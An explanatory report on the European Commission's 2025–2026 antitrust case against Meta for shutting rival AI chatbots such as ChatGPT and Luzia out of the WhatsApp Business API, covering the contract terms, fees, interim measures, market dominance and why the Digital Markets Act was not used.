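# The European Commission's antitrust case against Meta over AI assistants on WhatsApp

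## What is the case about, and who is involved?

The European Commission is investigating whether Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, broke EU competition law by closing WhatsApp to AI assistants that compete with its own. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for business users to bar rival general-purpose AI assistants, chatbots such as ChatGPT that answer questions and do tasks on any subject, from reaching people through the app. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available. After the Commission objected, Meta readmitted its rivals for a fee. The Commission provisionally concluded that the fee kept them out just as the ban had, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends. As of December 2026 the Commission has not decided whether Meta broke the law, and Meta's appeal against the order is pending before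 the EU's General Court.

Much of the dispute is about how people will come to use AI assistants. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of competition, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that WhatsApp is a key route to European users, and that the young market for assistants could tip towards one company before an ordinary investigation ends. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a Meta spokesperson told reporters in February that the Commission wrongly assumes WhatsApp's business interface is "a key distribution channel for these chatbots".

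### How an AI assistant works on WhatsApp

That interface is the WhatsApp Business API, which Meta also calls the WhatsApp Business Solution or Platform. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that lets one company's software use another's. This one lets businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp, as the Commission explained in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). For example, a shop can use it to send order notifications, and the maker of an AI assistant can use it to hold conversations.

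Suppose a user in Lyon wants help with a letter to her landlord. She opens a chat with the assistant's phone number, as she would with a friend's, and types her request. Meta passes the message through the API to the assistant provider's server. The provider's software feeds the text to its language model, which writes a draft. The server sends the draft back through the API, and Meta delivers it in the same chat. The provider bears the cost of running the model.

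Under the rules in Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), each message from a user starts a 24-hour "customer service window". During the window, a business can send free-form text, images or audio, which Meta calls service messages (earlier documents use the term "non-template messages"). After the window closes, the business can send only template messages, a format for things like promotions, order confirmations and login codes. If the user in Lyon writes at nine on Monday morning, the assistant can send service messages until nine on Tuesday morning, and a follow-up question at noon on Monday extends the window to noon on Tuesday. An assistant mostly answers questions, so nearly all its messages are service messages, and their price largely determines what its provider pays to use WhatsApp.

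Before October 2025 that price was zero. Meta charges only for messages from businesses to users, and its general price list left service messages free until the end of September 2026. Since 1 October 2026 Meta has charged businesses for service messages after the first 1,000 a month on each phone number. A restaurant may never send that many, but an AI assistant does once it has given a hundred people ten answers each.

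Meta's new terms treated companies differently depending on their main business. The Law Society Gazette's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* (2025) describes a ban on providers whose main service is AI, while other companies could still use AI for support functions such as answering customers. An airline could therefore keep a bot that traces lost luggage, even though it uses the same technical path as a general-purpose assistant.

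Unlike its rivals, Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, where users open it through a blue circle icon, as Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* recounts; it launched in Europe in March 2025, almost a year after its American launch. Users don't have to look up a phone number or start a chat with an unfamiliar business to find it. Meta owns both the assistant and the app, whereas every rival on WhatsApp depends on terms that Meta writes and can change.

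### What EU law forbids

The Commission is applying Article 102 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), which prohibits "any abuse by one or more undertakings [businesses] of a dominant position" in the EU's internal market or a substantial part of it. A parallel provision extends the rule to the European Economic Area (EEA), which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway to the EU states.

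A company holds a dominant position when it has enough market power to act largely independently of its competitors and customers. Dominance is specific to a market, so the Commission first identifies which products consumers regard as substitutes, given their characteristics, prices and uses, and the area in which competitive conditions are similar. It then looks at market shares. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021), a company with less than 40% of a market is unlikely to be dominant. Shares are only a first indication, so the Commission also considers how easily new competitors could enter the market, how much bargaining power buyers have, and whether the company is active at several levels of the supply chain.

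EU law allows a company to be dominant and to compete on its merits. But a dominant company has a "special responsibility" under that law not to distort competition, so conduct that would be harmless from a small firm can be illegal from a dominant one. The European Commission's examples of possible abuse include obliging customers to buy only from the dominant company, selling at a loss to drive out rivals, charging excessive prices, and refusing to supply something competitors need to operate in a neighbouring market.

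The last of these is closest to the WhatsApp case, which involves two markets. Meta is allegedly dominant in consumer messaging apps, and the alleged harm is in the market for general-purpose AI assistants, which is still taking shape. The Commission does not need to show that Meta is dominant in that second market. It is concerned that Meta is using its strength in messaging to win in AI. Ribera said that Meta seems to expect to "leverage the vast reach and likely dominance of WhatsApp" to benefit its own assistant.

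Even then, a dominant company can defend its conduct by showing that it was objectively necessary, or that it brought efficiencies that benefit consumers and outweigh the damage. CDE Almería's *The Commission adopts EU Guidelines on abusive exclusionary conduct by dominant undertakings* (2026) reports that both defences appear in guidelines on exclusionary abuse that the Commission adopted in 2026.

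### How the Commission runs a case

The Commission is the EU's executive body, and in competition cases it both investigates and decides. It can prohibit a practice or impose a fine without first going to court, and judges review the decision only if the company appeals. Its Directorate-General for Competition gathers the evidence, and the commissioners adopt the final decision together. National competition authorities can also enforce Article 102. Italy's authority had already begun proceedings against Meta over WhatsApp, so the Commission at first left Italy out of its own investigation.

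A case can begin with a complaint or on the European Commission's own initiative. Officials send the company requests for information and may inspect its premises and copy its records. Companies generally get at least two weeks to answer a request, according to the Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework* (2026), a description of its procedures written for an international network of competition authorities. If the initial evidence justifies further investigation and the matter is a priority, the Commission opens formal proceedings. The opening decision names the company and briefly describes the suspected infringement.

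The next major step is the statement of objections, which sets out the Commission's preliminary findings so that the company can answer them. The company may see the non-confidential documents in the file, reply in writing and request an oral hearing, and the Commission sometimes drops some or all of its objections as a result. If it still has concerns, it drafts a decision and consults a committee of national competition authorities before the commissioners adopt it. The decision can prohibit the conduct and impose a fine of up to 10% of the company's annual turnover. Alternatively, the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding without having to prove an infringement. There is no legal deadline for any of these steps.

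A company can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision against it. That court can also raise, reduce or cancel a fine. Whichever side loses there may appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on questions of law.

Most of the proceedings against Meta so far have followed a faster, provisional procedure for imposing interim measures, which are temporary orders to protect competition during an investigation. The Commission may impose them if it finds an infringement at first sight and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The statements of objections of February and April 2026, the June order and Meta's appeal all concern such measures. An interim decision does not prejudge the outcome of the main case, as the Commission stressed in *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026). The main case could therefore still end in Meta's favour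 or in a prohibition, whatever the result of the appeal.

### The parties

Meta's main products are its social networks and messaging apps, and it also sells online advertising. It competes in AI through Meta AI and Manus AI, a similar product that it had recently acquired when the Commission issued *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* in April 2026. Meta says that people can find AI assistants without WhatsApp, through app stores, websites, devices and operating systems. In a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), it also complained that the order would give "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it.

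Ribera speaks for the Commission in the case. In June, she explained its urgency by saying that authorities may have acted too slowly in earlier technology markets, where dominant companies became so entrenched that nobody could challenge them. The case also has a diplomatic side, because the Trump administration has called EU measures against American technology companies "discriminatory". Anticipating charges of protectionism, Ribera pointed out that half of the complainants are American AI companies.

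The best documented complainant is The Interaction Company of California, which makes an assistant called Poke. Two German entrepreneurs founded the company in 2024, according to GDN Online, and one of them, Marvin von Hagen, runs it. *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp* (Foo, 2026) also lists Agentik, a French startup, and an unnamed Spanish rival as complainants.

The Spanish company is probably Luzia, though the public evidence is indirect. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, that Luzia had talked to the Commission, and Ribera mentioned Luzia among the assistants available on WhatsApp before the ban. Neither called it a complainant. Lexology mentioned a Spanish complainant without naming it, and reported that the company feared Meta's fees in Italy could make WhatsApp an "unviable channel" for most competitors.

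The list is also probably incomplete. Only one of the three companies in Foo's account is American, so if Ribera's "half" is exact, at least one other American firm has complained. Meta refers to OpenAI heavily in its criticism of the order, and ChatGPT was available on WhatsApp before the ban, but press accounts do not list OpenAI among the complainants.

### Timeline

Most of the dates below come from the Commission's announcements. Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, gives the month of the appeal, and MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports the publication of the full decision. In her June remarks, Ribera wrongly dated the first statement of objections to 6 March 2026. The Commission's press release is dated 9 February, and Meta had already replied to the statement by 2 March.

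| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta announces the new terms, which apply at once to AI providers new to WhatsApp |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens formal proceedings for the EEA except Italy |
| December 2025 | Italy's competition authority imposes interim measures of its own |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect for AI providers already on WhatsApp |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission sends Meta a statement of objections on interim measures |
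| 2 March 2026 | Meta replies to the statement of objections |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta publishes a revised policy that readmits rival assistants for a fee |
| April 2026 | The Commission sends a supplementary statement of objections and extends its investigation to Italy |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals to the General Court |
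| 20 October 2026 | The Commission publishes the full text of its June decision |

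## What did Meta change in WhatsApp's business terms, and why?

On 15 October 2025 Meta added a section headed "AI Providers" to the WhatsApp Business Solution Terms, the contract that governs use of the WhatsApp Business API. The section bars AI companies from using the API to offer people an AI assistant unless the AI is only a minor part of the service. The rule applied immediately to newcomers, though they could still open a business account for other purposes. Companies that already offered an assistant on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to close it.

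The terms applied worldwide. Under pressure from competition authorities, Meta has since made exceptions, at first for a fee. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) permits general-purpose assistants only "where Meta is legally required to permit this use case". As of October 2026, this covers the EEA, Brazil and Türkiye, and the ban remains in force elsewhere.

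### The wording of the clause

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reproduced the clause in English in its decision of 25 November. It defines AI Providers as companies that supply or develop AI or machine-learning technology. Its examples include general-purpose assistants, generative AI platforms and large language models, and it also covers "similar technologies". This definition is so broad that it would seem to include a company that makes translation software, since general-purpose assistants are just one example in an open-ended list.

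The ban itself is narrower, because it depends on the service the provider offers on WhatsApp, whatever else the company sells. An AI Provider may not offer its technology through the API when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" available to users. Microsoft earns most of its money from other products, but its Copilot account on WhatsApp was solely an AI assistant, so the ban covered it. OpenAI could presumably still use the API to send its customers login codes.

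The ban applies to use of the API "whether directly or indirectly". Some businesses connect to WhatsApp through an intermediary, and Meta's general terms for WhatsApp Business allow companies to use the API on behalf of their own business customers (Meta, 2025). Without the word "indirectly", an AI company might have had such an intermediary run its assistant and argued that it was not using the API itself.

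PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that a business may still hire an AI company to supply the model behind its bot. The business may not let that company train models on WhatsApp data, even in anonymous or aggregate form, except to fine-tune a model for the business's exclusive use.

Under the clause, Meta decides "in its sole discretion" both whether a company is an AI Provider and whether AI is the main thing it offers. A company that disagrees has few options under the contract. Meta can suspend its access immediately for a breach, or end the agreement for no reason with 30 days' notice and a wind-down period of up to three months. Anyone who sues over the contract must do so in California.

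### Three examples

The ban clearly covered ChatGPT. OpenAI is an AI Provider because it develops large language models, and its WhatsApp number, 1-800-CHATGPT, was used only to offer a chatbot that would answer questions on any subject. The ban would have applied even if OpenAI had paid another company to run the number.

The terms still allow a travel agency's support bot, just as they allow the airline's luggage bot. The agency sells travel, so the AI is ancillary, even if the agency rents the model from OpenAI. Meta has confirmed that it was not targeting such bots, according to PPC Land.

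Suppose a company offers maths lessons on WhatsApp, with a language model that explains each topic and marks the exercises. The company could argue that it sells tutoring, just as the agency sells travel, and only uses AI to teach. But the pupil talks to the model throughout, and there would be no lesson without it, so Meta could just as reasonably call AI the primary functionality. Limiting the bot to maths wouldn't exempt it, because the clause covers more than general-purpose assistants. Meta's public explanations have focused on general-purpose chatbots, which suggests that it would allow the tutor, but the contract doesn't guarantee this, so the company would have to build its product without knowing. PPC Land sees a similar risk for a customer-service bot that also answers general-knowledge questions.

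Meta seems to have applied the clause narrowly. In its interim decision of 22 December, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) records Meta's statement that the change affected fewer than ten of the roughly 600,000 WhatsApp Business accounts in the EU that use the API. Meta put the share at 0.0013%, which is about eight accounts. A total that low can hardly include every specialised bot that runs on a language model.

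### The assistants that had to leave

The companies behind these accounts differed greatly in size and in how much they depended on WhatsApp. The Spanish company Factoria Elcano launched its assistant, Luzia, on WhatsApp and Telegram on 30 April 2023, and released a separate mobile app only in January 2024. ChatGPT, already the world's most popular assistant, joined WhatsApp in December 2024, and Copilot joined at about the same time. Perplexity, an AI search engine, followed in April 2025, according to APH Networks' *Meta Says No More General Purpose Chatbots on WhatsApp (Except Its Own)* (2025). Poke was still starting out in Europe when Meta announced the ban. Its maker, Interaction, had designed it to work inside messaging apps, mainly iMessage in the United States and WhatsApp in Europe. The Italian Competition Authority also found the smaller assistants Ira, Puch AI and Zapia on WhatsApp.

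WhatsApp let these companies reach people who would not have installed an AI app. Users could chat with ChatGPT there without an account. 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp bans AI chatbots from using its business API* (2025) explains that in some countries, WhatsApp traffic doesn't count towards mobile data limits, which made the app attractive to people on small data plans. OpenAI also had a defensive motive. In an internal document from June 2025, which it gave to the Italian authority, one of its listed aims was to "counter Meta's distribution advantage" by offering a product on Meta's own app.

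OpenAI published the largest user number on 21 October, when its *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) reported that more than 50 million people had chatted with ChatGPT on WhatsApp. This probably includes everyone who had ever tried it, because OpenAI told the Italian authority in December that it had only a few million weekly users on WhatsApp. BGR's *50M People Use ChatGPT On WhatsApp* (2025) compared the 50 million with the more than 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week overall, but the weekly figures put WhatsApp's share at about 1% at most. OpenAI had an interest in giving the authority a low weekly figure, since it was arguing that ChatGPT put little strain on Meta's systems. It also said that most of its WhatsApp users had never used ChatGPT before and that nearly all of them used it only there.

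The Italian authority published figures for Italy as ranges to protect confidential data. ChatGPT on WhatsApp had between 50,000 and 500,000 daily users there, and between 500,000 and one million weekly users. OpenAI said this was its highest average for the service anywhere. Microsoft said only that Copilot had helped "millions of people" on WhatsApp. The best indication of Luzia's growth is what Elcano paid Meta for conversations. By Elcano's account, the bill rose from about $5,000 a month shortly after launch to more than $1 million just over a year later.

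OpenAI blamed WhatsApp's change of terms for ChatGPT's departure and said it would have much preferred to stay. It asked users to download its app, create an account and link their phone number before 15 January 2026, after which they could no longer transfer their old conversations to ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page, *1-800-ChatGPT*, confirms that the WhatsApp service ended on that date.

Microsoft explained in *Copilot is leaving WhatsApp and other messaging apps* (2025) that Copilot users could not take their chat history with them, because it had never required them to log in on WhatsApp and so could not match their chats to an account. It advised them to save their chats with WhatsApp's export tool, although OpenAI had told its users that WhatsApp did not support exports. Microsoft withdrew Copilot from Telegram and Viber on the same day as from WhatsApp, and said that WhatsApp's new policy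 had contributed to that decision. Perplexity had not yet confirmed its departure when 9to5Mac reported on the terms in October.

Before leaving WhatsApp, OpenAI offered to contribute staff and money towards supporting its service, and Elcano asked Meta to exempt at least some kinds of messages, but neither succeeded. OpenAI then began prompting its WhatsApp users to switch to its app, but told the Italian authority that only a very small proportion did so. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users to its own app in 2024, it lost 50–60% of its monthly users. It expected to keep at most half of its WhatsApp users after the ban, and possibly almost none. Both companies wanted the authority to intervene, so they had reason to emphasise their losses. Meta replied that providers could post a message in the chat to send users elsewhere, and that people already used Luzia more in its own app than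 on WhatsApp.

### Meta's reasons

Meta first explained the ban to the press in October 2025. According to PPC Land, a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the API was meant "to help businesses provide customer support and send relevant updates". Meta said that general-purpose chatbots had burdened its systems with a growing volume of messages and needed a different kind of support, which it was not ready to provide.

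At a hearing before the Italian authority on 22 October, Meta went further, arguing that such chatbots had never fitted the platform's purpose, which would mean the new terms only clarified what the API was for. But Meta had itself encouraged developers to bring AI to WhatsApp. The Italian authority cites a document in which Meta promised them "access to APIs for AIs that make it possible to build new conversational experiences". The terms in force in February 2024 did not restrict other companies' chatbots, and by the time of the ban Luzia had been on WhatsApp for two and a half years.

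The argument about technical strain is harder to assess. In its written defence of 5 December, Meta said that chatbots caused disruptions even at low levels of use and that it expected the problem to grow. The public version of the Italian decision omits Meta's supporting details. OpenAI called the technical reasons implausible. It argued that its few million weekly users were a tiny fraction of WhatsApp's more than two billion, and that their messages used no more resources than any others because OpenAI's own servers generated the answers. But chatbots could still have made up a much larger share of traffic on the business API, which is a smaller system than WhatsApp as a whole. Meta has not published figures for that share.

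OpenAI also told the Italian authority that, in private talks, Meta had said supporting 1-800-CHATGPT and similar services took up too many resources, which Meta wanted to use for other things. When OpenAI offered to provide the resources itself, Meta replied that the matter was about strategic rather than commercial priorities. This is only OpenAI's version, but it fits Meta's public statements in October, when Meta talked about workload and support and did not mention disruptions.

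Money was another consideration. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told investors in the spring of 2025 that business messaging "should be the next pillar of our business". But as PPC Land notes, Meta's price list had no category for chatbots, so the company earned nothing from their replies to users. In December, Meta said that chatbots had undermined the business model behind its investment in WhatsApp and the API.

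Meta had created this situation fairly recently. Until November 2024 it charged for conversations with AI assistants, which is why Elcano's bills grew so quickly. It then made service messages free for all businesses, "including via AI-enabled conversational experiences". ChatGPT launched on WhatsApp the following month. Meta says the change concerned only businesses' communications with their customers, and that it never had general-purpose chatbots in mind. Even so, Meta could have started charging again, as it later did, without banning anyone. Whether any of its reasons could legally justify the ban depends on the rules about refusal of access.

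### How Meta AI entered WhatsApp

Meta gradually rolled out the Meta AI icon, which opens the assistant, to European users from March 2025. It also put an "Ask Meta AI" prompt in the search bar, so people could ask a question without opening a separate chat, and designed the assistant to answer in group chats.

WhatsApp users had not asked for Meta AI. In its 22 July decision opening a case on Meta AI's placement, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) found that users could not delete the icon or turn off the prompt in the search bar. Meta AI stayed at the top of the screen even for people who had added ChatGPT as a contact. By November, Meta had added an "Ask" button on the right of the search bar and an option to send a message to Meta AI when forwarding it.

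Users had some say over their data, but Meta's statements about its use were inconsistent. In the first Meta AI chat on WhatsApp, the company told users that it did not use their questions to improve the service. Elsewhere it offered a form for objecting to such use, and in April 2025 it announced that it would train its models on Europeans' interactions with Meta AI. In December it told the Italian authority that it was not then training its model on the interactions of users in Italy.

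Meta's executives said in April 2025 that people used Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any of the company's other apps. Meta AI had between 500,000 and one million daily users on WhatsApp in Italy that November, more than ChatGPT had there. But about 37 million Italians use WhatsApp, so about 1–3% of them used Meta AI on a given day. Meta told the authority that use in Italy was falling.

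## What did the Commission preliminarily find in February 2026?

On 9 February 2026, less than four weeks after the ban took full effect, the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections. Its preliminary view was that Meta is probably dominant in consumer communication apps in the EEA and is probably abusing that position by refusing other businesses, including the makers of AI assistants, access to WhatsApp. It also preliminarily concluded that competition needs urgent protection because the damage could be serious and irreparable. The Commission does not publish statements of objections, so the public knows the contents of this one from that day's press release, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), and from the June decision that followed.

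### What each conclusion requires

Article 102 applies only to dominant companies. If the Commission cannot show that Meta is dominant in a properly defined market, its other two conclusions also fail.

The Commission chose to treat the abuse as a refusal of access, one of several possible theories. Italy's authority had started from a different one, opening its case because Meta had pre-installed Meta AI in WhatsApp, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The Commission's objections concern the closing of the WhatsApp Business API, so the obvious remedy is to reopen it. Meta AI could keep its blue icon and its place in the search bar even if the Commission won on every point.

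The choice also exposes the Commission to a legal dispute, because the EU courts require proof of indispensability in some refusal cases. In February the Commission called WhatsApp "an important entry point" for assistants, which is a weaker claim than calling it indispensable.

To show urgency, the Commission must defend its prediction that Meta's conduct will raise barriers to entry and expansion and permanently marginalise smaller competitors. ChatGPT is not a good example of this harm, because at most about 1% of its weekly users reached it through WhatsApp, and it could lose them and remain the market leader. Luzia is a better example because it depended much more on WhatsApp.

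### What the statement left open

In February 2026, the Commission told Meta that its policy change appeared "at first sight" to breach EU competition rules. Meta still had the right to reply. AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* (2026) overstated this in its opening, which said the investigation had "found the US giant to be in breach", but made clear further down that the finding was preliminary.

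The statement of objections did not oblige Meta to do anything. The Commission said it intended to impose interim measures, but its February press release did not specify them. In April, it explained that it meant to make Meta readmit assistants on the conditions that applied before 15 October 2025. By then Meta had replaced the ban with a fee, which the February objections did not cover because it did not yet exist.

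The Commission also cannot use this procedure to fine Meta for the ban itself or to prohibit the policy permanently. To do either, it would have to send a separate statement of objections in the main investigation and prove the infringement to the full standard.

### Why the Commission left Italy out

The objections, like the investigation, covered every EEA country except Italy. The Commission wanted to avoid overlapping with the Italian proceedings, according to SCL's *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta’s new policy*.

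Without that exception, the proceedings the Commission opened on 4 December would have ended the Italian case just before the Italian authority imposed its own interim measures. Under Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003, which governs the enforcement of EU competition law, national authorities lose their power to apply Article 102 to a case once the Commission opens proceedings in it. The Commission also left Italy out of an investigation into Amazon in 2020, because the Italian authority was already looking at similar conduct.

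The split lasted until 15 April 2026, when the Commission extended its investigation to the whole EEA, as LexisNexis (2026) recorded.

### Power in one market, harm in another

The Commission preliminarily found that Meta has power in the market for consumer communication apps, which people use to message and call each other, and that the harm occurs in the market for general-purpose AI assistants.

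The WhatsApp Business API connects the two. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, according to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* by the competition-law scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026), which cites the full text of the June decision. People choose WhatsApp because their friends and relatives are on it. A business that wants to talk to those people inside the app has to accept Meta's terms, however many other suppliers of business software there are.

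Meta is much weaker in AI assistants than in messaging, as the low use of Meta AI among Italian WhatsApp users suggests. The Commission is concerned about how the fast-growing assistant market will develop.

Suppose the user in Lyon uses ChatGPT on her laptop but asks an assistant in WhatsApp when she is on her phone. If Meta AI is the only assistant there, it will probably get those questions. Meta then gains a regular user, and perhaps data that could improve its product, even though she still uses ChatGPT. A startup like Poke, whose assistant works inside messaging apps, may never reach her.

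Wolters Kluwer similarly argued in its analysis of the Italian case that Meta's conduct could make people less likely to use rival assistants, even if they keep several, and that Meta could benefit from increasing returns to scale. This means that a service gains more from each addition to its size. The law firm Steptoe, in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, also interprets the Commission's June decision as based on the idea that early access to WhatsApp may determine which assistants gain users and data.

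The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for harm to small companies such as Luzia's maker than for a general shift of users to Meta AI. The Commission needs to connect the two by showing that the market would be less competitive without those companies.

### What counts as a messaging app

Officials often test which products customers treat as substitutes by asking whether a lasting price increase of 5–10% on a paid product would drive away enough customers to make the increase unprofitable. If so, the products those customers would switch to belong in the same market.

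WhatsApp is free for consumers, so the Commission can't identify its substitutes by imagining a percentage increase in its price. It can instead imagine a decline in quality, such as more advertising or weaker privacy. If many people would respond by moving their chats to Telegram, Telegram is a substitute. Email probably isn't, because few people would move a family group chat to it.

The market definition affects how powerful Meta appears, since WhatsApp's share would be smaller if the market also included text messages and email. The Commission placed WhatsApp and Messenger among consumer communication apps, and listed Facebook and Instagram separately as social networks. One could question that division because Instagram also has private messages, but counting Instagram as a communication app would hardly help Meta, which owns it.

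The Commission had already used this category in 2014, when it examined Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, and the Italian authority adopted it in its own case against Meta.

The Commission treats the EEA as one geographic market, which makes sense for the product because the same app works throughout the area. Network effects are more local, because most people mainly message others in their own country. Direct Message News' *WhatsApp reaches 85% of European smartphones* (2026) puts WhatsApp's reach above 90% in Italy and Spain, so it must be below the 85% average in some other countries. A finding of dominance across the EEA could therefore hide places where WhatsApp is weaker.

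### The evidence for dominance

That 85% figure is the most direct published indication of WhatsApp's size in Europe, though it comes from a small news site. Figures from the Italian case provide a partial check. If WhatsApp's 37 million users in Italy are 90% of the country's smartphone owners, Italy has about 41 million smartphone owners, which is reasonable for a population of 59 million.

But reach is different from market share. Suppose that out of 100 smartphone owners, 85 use WhatsApp, 50 use Messenger and 35 use Telegram. WhatsApp reaches 85% of them. Many people use more than one app, so adding up each app's users gives a total of 170. WhatsApp's share of that total is 50%, and Meta's is 79% because it also owns Messenger. If the same people send nine out of ten messages through WhatsApp, its share measured by messages is 90%.

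The choice of measure therefore matters, particularly because the EU courts normally treat a market share of 50% or more as in itself evidence of dominance. The Commission gave no market shares in its February or June press releases.

According to Steptoe, the June finding rests on both WhatsApp's large European user base and strong network effects, which in the Commission's view make it hard for users to switch and for new apps to enter. A messaging app has network effects because each new user makes it more useful to everyone else.

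Group chats strengthen this effect. If one app reaches 85% of people and another reaches 40%, a random group of five has a 44% chance of all having the first app and only a 1% chance of all having the second. The larger app has about twice the reach but is over 40 times as likely to work for the whole group. Friends don't choose their apps at random, and a group can agree to install a new one, but someone has to persuade every member who doesn't already have it.

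A new competitor faces the same problem on a larger scale. It could build a better app than WhatsApp and still fail, because its first users would have almost nobody to message.

The Commission said in February that Meta was "likely to be dominant", and in June it concluded more specifically that Meta had at first sight held a dominant position since at least January 2023. That period covers Luzia's whole time on WhatsApp and the later arrivals of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. If the date holds, Meta was already dominant when it let these assistants in, and it cannot argue that it became dominant only after setting the terms. Schrepel notes, though, that every finding in the June decision is provisional.

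### Can users simply switch?

The best argument against dominance is that people can easily leave WhatsApp. Other messaging apps are free and quick to install, and people can keep several on one phone. If Meta made WhatsApp worse, users could switch to Telegram or Signal.

EU institutions have accepted this reasoning before. In 2013 the General Court upheld the Commission's approval of Microsoft's purchase of Skype, which the network equipment maker Cisco had challenged. The court held that large market shares in consumer communications might not last, because the sector was young and innovation was rapid. Less than a year later the Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, in part because it found that people could easily change apps and often used several at once.

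A person who switches to a new messaging app can't bring her contacts with her unless they install it too. If a user in Lyon gets Signal, she can write to the friends who also have it, but she still needs WhatsApp for her family, her landlord and the parents at her daughter's school. When WhatsApp announced new privacy terms in January 2021, millions of people installed Signal and Telegram. Many of them kept WhatsApp too, and it remains on most European phones.

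WhatsApp's position has also lasted. In 2013 the court doubted that market shares in such a new sector meant much, but according to the Commission, Meta had been dominant for more than three years by June 2026. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp meanwhile put two of the main messaging apps under one owner, so users who switch from WhatsApp to Messenger stay with Meta.

Meta can also point out that EU law now requires it to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp, so that people can leave the app and still write to their friends there. In time, this could weaken the network effects the Commission relies on. But the first services to connect are small newcomers, and they have not yet given many people a practical way to leave. The Commission's argument is the stronger one for a provisional finding, though a final decision would need detailed evidence of how people use their apps.

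Meta publicly answered the February objections on different grounds. A spokesperson told AFP that "there is no reason for the EU to intervene", because people can find AI assistants without WhatsApp.

That argument is about the legal test for refusal, not Meta's power in messaging. MLex's summary of the full decision likewise listed three of Meta's arguments that the Commission had rejected: that access was unnecessary, that technical pressures justified the exclusion, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. Meta may have contested dominance in its written replies, and it can still do so in the main case.

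### Why the Commission did not use the Digital Markets Act

The EU also has a newer law for companies like Meta, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Under it, the Commission designates the largest platform companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services, and they must then meet a fixed list of duties. The Commission designated Meta in September 2023, in the *Commission Decision of 5.9.2023 designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (2023). WhatsApp is one of 23 designated services, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission has already fined Meta €200 million under the DMA over the choice it gave users between paying for its services and seeing advertising, and Meta has appealed.

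Designation differs from dominance because it depends largely on size, including a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, and doesn't require the Commission to define a market first.

This would have made the DMA an attractive option. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*, says the DMA procedure is simpler and potentially faster, and lets the Commission avoid complex economic arguments about market definition and exclusionary effects. The possible penalties are the same. Under the DMA, the Commission could have avoided debating whether people can switch from WhatsApp to Telegram.

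To use the Digital Markets Act, the Commission would have needed a duty that Meta had broken, and Steptoe found none that properly fits. The closest in subject is Article 7, which requires gatekeepers to make their messaging services interoperable with others. BirdyChat was one of the first services to use it, according to the European Commission's *DMA Review*. Its users can exchange messages with WhatsApp users without either side installing the other app.

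OpenAI wanted WhatsApp users to be able to chat with ChatGPT itself, through an interface that Meta had built for businesses, rather than with people on another messaging service. Article 7 of the DMA gives rights to providers of services that let people communicate with each other, and a chatbot is not obviously such a service. The Commission could have tried a broader reading, but it would then have had to defend a new interpretation of the DMA while seeking an urgent order.

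Two other duties do not fit the case. Article 6(12) requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access for business users, which might have been useful in the later dispute over Meta's fee. But as Macfarlanes explained when discussing YouTube, it applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks, so it does not cover WhatsApp's messaging service either. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own products above those of others, but Meta had removed its rivals from WhatsApp altogether, so there was nothing to rank.

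On 16 July 2026 the Commission used the DMA to order Google to give competing AI assistants equal access to features on Android devices, as the law firm Hausfeld describes in *Reaching tipping point*. The DMA contains a specific duty to open operating systems such as Android to other companies' services, but no equivalent duty for the business interface of a messaging app.

Hausfeld suggests that the Commission may have chosen antitrust law against Meta because the apparent infringement was serious and the need to act was urgent. Urgency alone is not a convincing explanation, because antitrust cases usually take longer than Digital Markets Act (DMA) cases, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026), and the DMA also allows interim measures. But Steptoe notes that the Commission can impose those measures only if a gatekeeper appears to have broken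 one of the duties listed in the DMA.

The two cases also moved at about the same speed. The interim order came 187 days after the Commission opened the Meta investigation, and the measures against Google came 170 days after it opened the Android proceedings. But Meta had five working days to comply, while Google has until August 2027 to implement most of its measures.

The gap in the DMA is therefore the more likely reason. According to a white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation, the Commission has said that the DMA "will not be able to tackle every competition issue" in AI. In its April 2026 review of the DMA, the Commission described competition law as a complementary instrument and decided not to propose revising the DMA for now.

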